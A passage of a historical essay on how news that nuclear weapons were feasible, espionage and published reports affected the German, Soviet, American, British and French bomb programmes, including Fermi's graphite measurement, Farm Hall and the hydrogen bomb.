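The quickest way to a chain reaction was a reactor that ran on natural uranium. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do, so such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Graphite would work only if carbon absorbed few enough neutrons. Physicists express this absorption as a cross section, measured here in millibarns, or thousandths of a barn. The German physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that carbon would be useless above 7.8 millibarns.

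In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section as 3.0 millibarns. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the number secret when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him to. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the best German graphite, made by Siemens, and got 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of it and subtracted 1.7 for impurities found in the ash, which left 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. Bothe concluded that even the purest carbon that industry could make would hardly work as a moderator.

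In the traditional account, this mistake kept Germany from building a reactor. Weart thought in 1976 that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because the Germans abandoned carbon and never obtained enough heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted the supply of heavy water from Norway. Heisenberg encouraged the traditional account, and in 1967 he blamed Bothe's result on air trapped between the graphite blocks.

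Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked Bothe's experiment with a computer simulation. They found that air could not explain his result, because even 1% would have more than doubled the absorption. Bothe and Fermi both used the same inaccurate figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which distorted their results by about 20%. The larger problem was boron, a strong neutron absorber. The Siemens graphite contained only about seven boron atoms per million, and Bothe missed them because much of the boron escapes when graphite burns. Fermi had run into the same puzzle with American graphite within two weeks of Bothe, and his own figure of 3.0 for absorption was close to the modern value almost certainly by luck.

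With the errors corrected, the Siemens graphite had an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest American graphite and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon, though his judgement held for the graphite he could get. Park and colleagues conclude that a reactor built with that graphite would have been impractically large.

The Germans discovered for themselves that their sample was at fault, which they would also have learned from Fermi's number. Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron impurity in April 1941, and the Army acknowledged it when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The Army still rejected carbon, because it thought that purifying it further was practically impossible. Siemens had once used American petroleum coke, but those imports had stopped in January 1940, three months before Fermi had anything to publish. By 1942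 Germany was short of coke even for steel. The Army would support only research that was certain to be useful soon, and it handed the project to a civilian ministry.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They kept going because physicists came across an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42, and because they had a high enough war priority to take over a manufacturer's production. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942.

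Materials and priorities are a more convincing explanation than the traditional one, because the Germans had most of the missing information before the Army made its decision. Publication in 1940 might still have let them start on purification earlier. Wellerstein gives more weight than Park and colleagues to the German failure to understand the impurities, but he too thinks Germany had no bomb mainly because it never seriously tried to build one. In 1941 its leaders thought they were winning the war without one.

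Secrecy also hurt the Allies. According to Weart, the British followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice, but Fermi's result could have changed their minds.

### How closely the decisions followed the answers

The French neutron count was a level 5 answer about chain reactions but only level 1 about bombs. The main evidence that it moved governments is how quickly the letters followed. That timing is suggestive, but physicists had been talking about chain reactions since January, and Joos wrote after hearing Hanle's talk on a "uranium burner", so the French paper may have been only one of his reasons. The letters led to research programmes, which cost far less than factories.

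Frisch and Peierls gave a critical size (level 5) and a way of separating the uranium (level 4). Their memorandum led directly to a decision, because Tizard had Thomson's group formed to examine it. The MAUD report added a cost and a date, which put it at level 2 as well. Bush took the report seriously enough to order a check of its results, but he had other reasons to act. He and Conant knew that German physicists had a long head start. In its report to the President that November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) attributed the urgency to recent progress in separating uranium.

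Fermi's carbon measurement was a level 5 answer that supported a level 4 yes to graphite reactors. The best evidence of its effect comes from America, where it was kept secret but still used. According to Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Alexander Sachs, who was lobbying the White House for more support, reported the Columbia results in a letter to General Watson on May 15, 1940, and they strengthened his case. Bothe's measurement was also a level 5 answer, and the German Army took it as a level 4 no to graphite. The Army's review gave carbon's absorption as the reason for rejecting graphite, so the measurement played a part, but the Army would still have lacked the coke even with a better measurement.

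## What Hiroshima told the Soviet Union

By August 1945 the Soviet government had known for nearly four years that British scientists considered an atomic bomb feasible, and it had had a description of the American plutonium bomb for about two months. Its own project was still a small laboratory. Two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority, and four years later Soviet scientists tested one. The news that a bomb had worked mattered, but it was not the only thing that had changed. In the same two weeks, the war ended and the United States published an account of how to make the bomb's materials, and the bombing itself gave Stalin a new reason to be afraid.

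### A project of a thousand people

Soviet physicists had started from much the same point as their colleagues in Birmingham. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a critical mass of 10 kg, using a method that Peierls had published the year before. The historian David Holloway recounts this in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) and adds that Peierls had wondered whether to publish the method. Germany invaded in June, before they could publish their figure, and the work stopped. According to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the prevailing view before the war was that a technical solution was at least 15 to 20 years away.

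A Soviet agent in London passed the MAUD Committee's findings to Moscow that autumn, but for a year they had almost no effect. The German army was advancing on Moscow, so the Soviet Union had no resources to spare for a weapon that might be ready in three years. Beria, who already distrusted his spies, suspected that the material was too good to be genuine. By Shamberg's account, Stalin did not believe that anyone could make so powerful a bomb, and took the first reports for disinformation meant to divert Soviet resources from the war. The findings were right that a bomb was feasible, and their arrival in Moscow is the closest case in this history to a rival overhearing an oracle's "yes."

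The Allies also revealed their project once enough physicists stopped publishing on fission, as Szilard had argued they should. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the gap in foreign journals, concluded that other countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge him to start. An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, drew the same conclusion from the missing papers and told his agents abroad to find the laboratories.

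In September 1942 Stalin ordered research into whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, who soon took charge of the research, read the British report that autumn and judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Even so, he doubted that he could find the people and materials in wartime, or that he should try. By the end of April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. A year later the uranium mines of Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. In May 1945, with Germany beaten, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for another 400 people. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about a thousand people at the time, perhaps fewer.

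Soviet intelligence eventually collected about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The most valuable pages concerned plutonium. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another, as in a gun. Plutonium splits spontaneously too often for that, so a plutonium bomb has to use implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. With no plutonium samples to study, Soviet physicists learned this from Klaus Fuchs, who sent a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945.

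Kurchatov could show this material to very few colleagues. Many of the others assumed that a second team was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for extraordinary intuition.

### From Potsdam to the decree of 20 August

The Americans tested their plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and soon after, at the Potsdam Conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the project. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July and expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. This report probably reached Stalin just before he left for the conference. Holloway has found no good evidence of when Stalin understood that the test had succeeded, and no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan.

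On 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, Stalin received the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. According to the American record of their talk, which appears in The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, Stalin said that Soviet scientists thought the atomic bomb a very difficult problem and had tried to solve it without success. He said the Germans had evidently got no results either, and England had got nowhere despite its excellent physicists.

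Stalin's remarks to Harriman are not reliable evidence of what he believed. His own intelligence service had obtained the British report in 1941, so he had good reason to know that England had made progress. His remark about Soviet failure was true but incomplete, and it was also what he would have wanted Washington to think. Harriman gave Stalin more useful information than he received. He confirmed the scale and cost that Truman had already announced, and added that for a long time nobody had dared to expect success. The Americans had become certain that the bomb would work only a few days before Truman spoke to Stalin at Potsdam, so no spy could have confirmed it for Stalin before then.

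On 20 August Stalin signed decree 9887, which set up a nine-member Special Committee headed by Beria and a First Chief Directorate to run the plants. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the committee's only physicists. The committee was to find uranium at home and abroad, build an industry to process it, and produce an atomic bomb. No other department could interfere with the Directorate or ask what it was doing. The decree also ordered Beria to organise more spying on the American uranium industry and atomic bombs, so some of the later espionage was a response to Hiroshima.

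The Soviet project grew much larger after Hiroshima. In September the committee set out to bring in 20 more research institutes, and in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense. According to official figures for 1951 cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people were involved in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Prisoners did much of the mining and building. The total was more than four times the American project's peak workforce, as given in *The Manhattan Project*. However, the Soviet total dates from two years after the first test and includes many miners, so it overstates the workforce needed for the first bomb.

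Kurchatov's experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, and a larger one for making plutonium followed in June 1948. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that closely followed the American plutonium design. The speed astonished Americans, but the bomb was two years behind the Soviet schedule, because Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947.

### What four kinds of help were worth

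Four things could have helped the Soviet Union test a bomb so soon: the news that a bomb worked, the stolen designs, the published account of American methods, and the supply of uranium. Arguments about the timing often fail to separate them. Each could bring the test forward only by shortening whatever was delaying it at the time. Even a perfect design, for example, would not have saved any time if it then sat unused for two years for lack of plutonium.

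The effect of the news is the hardest of the four to measure. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books lists the knowledge that the bomb would work among the advantages of the Soviet scientists, who took about as long as the Americans although their country was in ruins. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the news, since the Soviet team also had the stolen designs. The May 1945 request for another 400 people is a better guide. It would have given Kurchatov a bigger laboratory but no plutonium plant, and a laboratory could not have produced enough plutonium for a bomb. If Stalin had carried on at that pace, the delay would have lasted until something else persuaded him to build the plants.

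Estimates of how much time the stolen designs saved the Soviet Union vary. Holloway wrote in his book that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two or three years. His main reason was the strength of prewar Soviet physics, chemistry and engineering. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives his view more loosely, as months or even years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) puts the saving at six months to two years. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, thinks it an open question whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty".

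The production schedule supports some of Gordin's doubt. Fuchs's description arrived three years before the plutonium reactor started, so a competent team could have spent those years on its own design without delaying the test. But it might well have designed the wrong bomb. Without Fuchs, Khariton's team would probably have learned that a plutonium gun was unworkable only after Soviet reactors had made some plutonium, and would then have had to start on implosion. The alternative was a uranium gun, but Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway's dates therefore look reasonable, though *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* fairly describes them as a subjective guess, not the result of a model.

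Participants' memories do not settle the matter, because the scientists and the intelligence services each have a reputation to protect. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute in Russia over how much credit each side deserves.

The American government published much of the rest itself. The Smyth Report came out on 11 or 12 August 1945 (accounts differ), less than a week after Hiroshima, and explained in general terms how the Americans had separated uranium and made plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, allowed this because he thought that the real secrets were technical details and that journalists would soon work out the general picture. His critics replied that the general picture would itself save a rival time. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. The report answered the level 4 question about methods several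 times over, by showing Soviet planners which methods had succeeded and, through its omissions, which probably had not.

Soviet readers studied the Smyth Report closely. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found that the Russian translation included a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect of fission products had nearly stopped the big American reactors. That sentence was in the Army's first edition but not in the later Princeton edition, which the translators mainly followed. They had evidently compared the two, and the deletion would have shown them which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

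How much time the report saved is unclear. Beria's agents had already supplied much of the same information, and the Soviet Union pursued every route, including heavy-water reactors, rather than using the report to narrow its search to one method. The report's particular advantage was that it was public, so Kurchatov could give it to the thousands of engineers who were new to the subject. He had to hide the stolen papers from most of his own staff.

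Uranium was the tightest constraint at the start. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough. Kurchatov's first reactor needed 45 tons, and the 1943 plan for Soviet mines had been 4 tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate, filling the reactor would have taken more than eleven years. Khariton and a colleague solved the immediate problem by finding about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt, Germany. Khariton later said that, by Kurchatov's reckoning, this saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and those supplied the production reactors. The CIA estimated that German specialists probably brought Soviet production of uranium metal forward by 6 to 12 months.

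| Help | Who made the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Holloway | 2 to 3 years |
| Espionage | National Museum of Nuclear Science & History | 6 months to 2 years |
| Espionage | Gordin | possibly none |
| Uranium found in Germany | Kurchatov, according to Khariton | 1 year on the first reactor |
| German specialists | CIA | 6 to 12 months on uranium metal |

These figures can't be added together, because the German uranium and the German specialists helped with the same early stage, and a year saved on the first reactor did not necessarily save a year on the bomb. The four kinds of help also made one another more valuable. For example, Beria had feared that the stolen reports were a hoax, but Hiroshima proved that the American bomb was real, though his scientists still checked the details in the reports.

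### Why American forecasts were late

American officials knew that Hiroshima had shown everyone that an atomic bomb could be built, and they tried to estimate how long the Soviet Union would take to build one. Gordin collects their forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
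| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Actual test | | August 1949 |

The CIA's forecast was less than a year old when the Soviet test took place, and even the earliest date it gave was about ten months too late. Groves's forecast was the least accurate on the list, although he knew more about building a bomb than anyone else on it.

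Groves assumed that Soviet industry was too backward and too badly damaged to do the work. He also knew, as most forecasters did not, that a trust under his control held 97% of the world's known uranium. Both obstacles were real, and Gordin agrees that they slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people had a reason to look for it. Groves was also judging what the Soviet economy could manage under normal conditions, while Stalin was willing to starve the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and use prisoners. The forecasters also left out the spies. Most did not know about them, and Groves, who knew the most, seems not to have considered them.

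The physicists came closer, partly by luck. They thought the physics was the hard part and that Soviet physicists were good. They underrated the industrial work, but it went faster than it otherwise would have because Stalin forced it, and the Soviet work on the physics was already well under way before 1945.

Gordin's other complaint is that few forecasters said what they were forecasting. In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science" in perhaps two years, which might mean a theory, a reactor or a bomb. Others said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948. These failures matter to any government that hopes to estimate how long it has after a feasibility answer leaks. The American forecasters knew exactly what the weapon was and had only one serious rival to study, but they still erred, most of all in estimating how much that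 rival would spend, which the news of Hiroshima had just changed.

### Was feasibility the only secret?

Other scientists shared Wiener's view that the bomb's one real secret was that it could be built. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that they argued this in the late 1940s to resist demands for more secrecy. They therefore had an interest in playing down the other secrets, but the Soviet case provides better evidence for their view than they could have had at the time.

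In June 1945 Moscow had a description of the bomb and a project of about a thousand people. By the end of August the whole state was supporting the work, though the description was the same. Apparently it took the demonstration to start a crash programme, since the blueprint had not been enough. Harriman's remark supports this, because if the Americans themselves were unsure until July, a sceptical Beria could hardly have been sure from their papers. A scientist in 1946 could also have argued that physicists everywhere have access to the same facts of nature, as Zeldovich and Khariton's work on critical mass shows.

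Wellerstein explains that generals like Groves expected secrecy to delay a determined country and raise the cost of its bomb, not to stop it for ever. By that standard, the practical knowledge was well worth guarding. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that even a short delay could have mattered, since Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would keep the Americans out.

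A more damaging objection is that Stalin may already have believed a bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* says that secret reports during the war overturned the assumption that such a weapon was out of reach. Kurchatov had been persuaded in 1942. But before August 1945, Stalin had not seen one bomb destroy a city, Japan surrender days later, or the United States hold the weapon alone. The New York Review of Books, summarising Holloway, says that Stalin did not expect a war soon but feared that Washington would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. If so, Hiroshima changed how much he valued a Soviet bomb much more than whether he thought one was possible.

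The search model multiplies belief by the value of success, so more confidence and more fear can have the same effect on the budget, which is why these explanations are so hard to tell apart. But if Stalin had already given the bomb an even chance, certainty could only double the expected return, whereas fear could multiply the value of a bomb many times over. Doubling might still have been enough to make a full programme worth starting. The end of the war also freed people and factories, but peace in Europe alone had not produced a crash programme. Kurchatov and Beria made only a modest request in May, after Germany had surrendered.

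The three weeks between the American test and Hiroshima are the closest we have to a test of the two explanations, because Stalin could have known then that the bomb worked without having seen what it did to a city. Zhukov, Molotov and Gromyko, all at Potsdam, recalled him saying something like the Soviet project must speed up. If he gave such an order, belief in feasibility deserves more of the credit. But they wrote their memoirs long afterwards, and Holloway found no change in Soviet plans for the war with Japan until Hiroshima, when Stalin brought the attack forward by 48 hours. The crash programme came two weeks later. I would not put much weight on the memoirs against this timing, but we can't tell from it which part of the news moved him.

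Hiroshima also did not settle whether Soviet scientists could do what the Americans had done. Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the project's managers, wrote that it was the reactor's success in December 1946 that gave everyone confidence they were on the right course. Beria, watching the same reactor start, asked how he could be sure it was running. He was still suspicious shortly after the Soviet test in August 1949, when he drove out to find Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had officially observed the American tests of 1946, and asked him whether this explosion had looked the same.

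## How confirmation narrows a search: Farm Hall and the hydrogen bomb

Hiroshima changed how much Stalin was willing to spend. News of a success can also change how specialists think about the problem. A physicist who had calculated that a weapon was infeasible learns from the news that the calculation contains a mistake, and usually has some idea where to look for it.

Suppose the calculation rests on three independent assumptions, and the physicist is 95% sure of the first, 90% sure of the second and 70% sure of the third. The weapon is feasible unless all three hold, so before any news arrives it has a 40% chance of being feasible. A trustworthy yes rules out the case in which all three hold, which raises the chance that the third assumption is wrong from 30% to 75%. The chance that the first is wrong rises only from 5% to 12%. The physicist should now check the third assumption first,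 even though the yes didn't mention it.

This helps only if the mistake is among the things the physicist already doubts. A bare yes can make existing ideas more credible, as it did for the eight candidate methods in the earlier example, but it can't supply the right idea if the physicist hasn't thought of it.

### Ten Germans hear about Hiroshima

From July to December 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. They included Werner Heisenberg, Otto Hahn and Paul Harteck. The staff translated the recordings into English on the spot and sent them to a few senior British and American officials (Europhysics News, 2007). Most of the ten had worked on uranium during the war. According to Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics*, they believed they were far ahead of the Allies.

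The German physicists at Farm Hall heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August. The British report on their reactions, printed in GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, records that they at first thought the news was a bluff to make Japan surrender, and believed it only after the official announcement. Heisenberg asked whether anyone had used the word uranium, and when told no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. Their disbelief was reasonable because they thought they led the field and had not yet built a working reactor, so a wartime government that claimed to have a bomb was probably lying.

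Once he accepted the news, Heisenberg tried to work out how the Allies had done it. That night he estimated that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He had calculated that a chain reaction needs about eighty doublings to run through the material, worked out how far the neutrons would wander in that many steps, and assumed a sphere large enough to keep nearly all of them inside. His estimate was too high because a bomb can lose many neutrons and still work, provided that each generation is larger than the last. On 14 August, eight days later, he gave the others a lecture with a proper theory, and his answer was now in kilograms.

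Even without Truman's remark about the small explosive charge, the news of the bomb gave the Germans reason to doubt their estimate that one needed a ton of uranium-235. A separation plant producing 100 grams a day, the rate Frisch and Peierls had once imagined, would take 27 years to make a ton. The Allies had evidently needed far less, unless their plants were much more productive than anything the Germans had considered.

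Horst Korsching, one of the younger men, was more impressed by the organisation. In the *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*, he says the Americans are evidently capable of cooperating on a tremendous scale. He adds that this would have been impossible in Germany, where each group called the others unimportant, and a colleague shouts at him for saying so.

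### What Heisenberg had known before

If Heisenberg already knew the right answer, the lecture shows only that he could remember it. Some evidence suggests he did know. Hahn reminded him on the first evening that he used to talk of 50 kg, and the anonymous German report of 1942, which may reflect his views, gave 10 to 100 kg. But his uranium report for the Army, written in 1939 and 1940, suggests he didn't, because it contains many equations for a reactor but no derivation for a bomb, although he could easily have supplied one.

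His defenders and critics disagree about why he hadn't done the calculation. In Gottstein's sympathetic account, Heisenberg found early on that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too long and cost too much for a country at war, and he refrained from working out a precise critical mass. He was then relieved that nobody made him choose between building a bomb and risking his life by refusing. At Farm Hall, the prisoners put together the explanation that they had kept the bomb from Hitler, which Physics Today regards as self-serving. The recordings deserve more weight here than the memoirs because, as The New York Review of Books points out, the earlier German testimony came well after the events.

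Heisenberg does not seem to have done the critical-mass calculation carefully before August 1945, and for the effect of the news, this matters more than whether he avoided it or never saw that he needed it. If he had done it, he would hardly have told his friends, in what he thought was a private conversation, that a bomb needed about a ton of uranium-235. He had the training and most of the data years earlier, but he did the work when he learned that somebody else's bomb had exploded.

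But the eight days measure only his thinking time. He had no laboratory or uranium, and nobody was going to build anything from his lecture.

### The advice to postpone the first hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and uses a fission bomb to start the process. When Truman decided in January 1950 that the United States should try to build one, nobody knew how. McGeorge Bundy, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, describes the seven-minute meeting at which Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. His advisers had given him a feasibility answer without knowing how to build the weapon.

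The existing American design soon failed. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Calculations by Stanislaw Ulam, Enrico Fermi and others showed that the fuel would be very hard to ignite and would then probably go out, and Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. He wrote that the results would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Early in 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller found that they could get round the problem by using the energy of a separate fission bomb to compress the fuel strongly before it burned. Bethe attributed the discovery to a series of accidents, and thought it would be a "most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

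If he was right, the Soviet Union had good reason to doubt that anyone could build such a bomb, and a successful American test would remove that doubt. In the late spring of 1952, Secretary of State Dean Acheson set up an arms control panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, with Bundy as secretary. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts how the panel, to Acheson's surprise, tried to prevent the test planned for that autumn and to ban all thermonuclear testing.

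Bush and Oppenheimer explained their reasoning in 1954, at the hearings on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Oppenheimer said the panel had expected the Soviets to get "a lot of information" out of the test. Bush said he was sure the test had helped them, because he had headed the group that reviewed the debris of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The Americans had learned from that debris what type of bomb it was and a good deal about how the Soviets had built it.

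But Bush cared more about reaching an agreement with the Soviet Union to hold no thermonuclear tests. It would need no inspectors, because each side would detect a violation at once. He thought the first test would end the chance for such an agreement. Both of his arguments depended on the fact that radioactive debris drifts across borders, where it can expose a broken promise and also carry information about the bomb.

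The panel found no support in Washington. Acheson thought the test had too much momentum to stop, and by Bundy's account nobody asked Truman to delay it for the sake of a ban. People proposed a short delay for other reasons. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Hair of Physicists (1930s)*, a page of blog posts, reproduces parts of a letter Bethe wrote that September. Bethe wanted to wait until about 15 November so that the test would not become an issue in the presidential election or frighten Western Europe. He didn't mention what the Soviets might learn. Galison and Bernstein write that Truman himself tried to move the test past election day, but his advisers thought even a brief delay too wasteful. By Bundy's account, though, Truman thought the idea would let politics into a matter of national security.

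The test, called Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 and released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT. The government tried to keep it secret, but *Time* magazine telephoned within hours to ask whether the hydrogen bomb had just gone off. As Wellerstein remarks, the Soviet Union was bound to notice an explosion that size in the Pacific.

### Did Soviet scientists read the fallout?

On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion and released the equivalent of 400,000 tons of TNT, about one twenty-sixth as much as the American Mike test. Its designers could not scale it up to millions of tons. The first Soviet bomb based on the same principle as Mike exploded on 22 November 1955, three years and three weeks after Mike.

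Hirsch and Mathews think the debris from Mike may have given the Soviets the essential idea. Bethe told them the heavy elements in it would have shown a competent group that the fuel had been strongly compressed. He named Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, as someone who could have drawn that conclusion. They asked whether the Soviets would have needed about three years to absorb the information and build a bomb, and he said that was exactly what he thought. The question was leading, and Bethe admitted he couldn't prove the theory. Hirsch and Mathews themselves say nobody knows whether the Soviets used the fallout.

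Their best supporting case is Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they got the idea of compression from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. This account is second-hand, and the dates fit less well than Bethe suggested. He thought the British had taken about three years, as the Soviets had, but De Geer (1991) dates the first successful British fusion device to 15 May 1957, less than eighteen months after the Soviet test. If the British story is true, the Soviets took twice as long with the same kind of clue.

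De Geer also doubts the physics of the argument. Hirsch and Mathews rely on signs in the debris that the material had been exposed to an exceptionally dense burst of neutrons, but *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* contends that this would not have been enough to reveal the trick. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos after Bethe, raised a similar doubt in Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. He accepted that the Americans had learned about Soviet bombs from debris, but not that the Soviets could have deduced Mike's construction in the same way. The two cases do differ, because the Americans in 1949 were looking for signs of a kind of bomb they had already built, while the Soviets would have had to recognise a principle they had not yet thought of.

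Soviet participants, among them Sakharov and the weapons physicist G. A. Goncharov, described the idea as their own, dated it to the spring of 1954, and said their side had bungled the analysis of the fallout. Wellerstein notes that this account protects Soviet dignity, so it isn't conclusive. But the chronology gives it some support. If Soviet scientists had found the secret in the debris of November 1952, it is not obvious why they would have taken nearly a year and a half to act on it, or why they would have tested a different design the following August.

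Soviet scientists could have got the idea in other ways. Hirsch and Mathews argue that Klaus Fuchs, who left Los Alamos in 1946, could have passed on only the design that failed. But Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* traces the idea of compressing material with radiation to a patent that Fuchs filed with John von Neumann in May 1946. If he sent it to Moscow, as later Russian accounts suggest, Soviet scientists had part of the answer for years without seeing its use. A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman instead credits another spy at Los Alamos. Historians quoted in the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) found the book's case sketchy but worth investigating. Teller and others thought Sakharov was clever enough to have invented the bomb unaided.

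The Mike test could have helped Soviet scientists even if they never analysed any samples. They knew the limits of their own layered design, and an explosion many times larger meant that the Americans had something better. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought it very probable that the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come much later without Mike. He credited both the fallout and the knowledge that such a bomb worked. The effect of the knowledge is easier to believe, because it required no lucky sample or brilliant inference. But no one can say how many months that knowledge saved, since Soviet scientists were already working on the problem and another series of American tests began in March 1954, around the time they found their answer.

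### France knew it could be done

By the mid-1960s the feasibility of a hydrogen bomb was common knowledge, but that did not make every newcomer quick.

| Country | First fission test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
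| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

The first four intervals get steadily shorter, as one would expect if each success encouraged the next country. But France took longer than the United States, even though it had four earlier successes to learn from and the United States had none.

Pierre Billaud, who directed the French weapons design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, gives the fullest account of why. His team knew that hydrogen bombs worked, what fuel they burned, and roughly how large and powerful the American ones in Europe were. But they had no idea how to make the fuel burn well, and no money to find out, because the Defence Ministry wanted simpler weapons first and refused to pay for the research. Then de Gaulle realised that China might overtake France, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968.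 When he visited Limeil that month, Billaud would not promise a date, and soon afterwards Billaud lost his post.

In January 1967 Billaud, by then an adviser in Paris, circulated a report arguing that the fuel had to be compressed before it was heated. In early April Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, worked out how a separate fission bomb could supply the energy. This was essentially the idea Teller and Ulam had found sixteen years before, but almost nobody took it up. Carayol was reserved, his note was short and hard to follow, and he had not even classified it. Luc Dagens, who led the fusion work, believed in the design but carried on with his own. Billaud admits he found its shape odd and did not react well to it.

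The note was still lying there in early September, when the new head of research, Jean Viard, called about twenty scientists together to agree on a programme. Nobody argued, and Viard scheduled tests of three devices for the following summer, two based on Dagens's ideas and one on Carayol's.

### A hint from London

Sir William Cook had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s. Billaud reports that Cook approached the French military attaché in London, Colonel André Thoulouze, at several embassy parties. The British, like the Americans and the Soviets, could tell from the debris of French tests that France was making no progress. Cook told Thoulouze that the French should look for something simpler.

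On 19 September 1967 Thoulouze brought more information to four officials in Paris. It was brief and purely technical, with no drawings or detailed calculations. One of them, Paul Bonnet, immediately declared that Carayol's design was right. Two days later the managers redirected the whole test programme to that design. They ordered two devices, and a third in case the British had misled them. The first exploded on 24 August 1968, eleven months after the meeting, and the second worked on 8 September, but they never tested the third.

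Billaud was not at the meeting and learned its details from Viard. He also had a stake in the story, because the minister named him as one of the three scientists chiefly responsible for the success, and he strongly disputed a rival's claim to be the father of the French bomb. But if he had wanted all the credit for his colleagues, he would have had little reason to publicise British help. He identified Cook in 1996, after a French journalist had learned that the secret information came from Britain. He is less convincing on Cook's motive. He is almost certain that Cook acted with his government's approval, to soften de Gaulle's opposition to British entry into the Common Market, but his only evidence is private conversations with participants.

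Cook's message resembles an oracle's yes to a question about a named method, except that the French never asked him about Carayol's design, and Billaud is sure that Cook had never heard of it. Cook described something, and the French found the matching idea in their own files. An oracle would have needed to describe less, because there were three devices on the schedule and two yes-or-no questions could have identified the right one.

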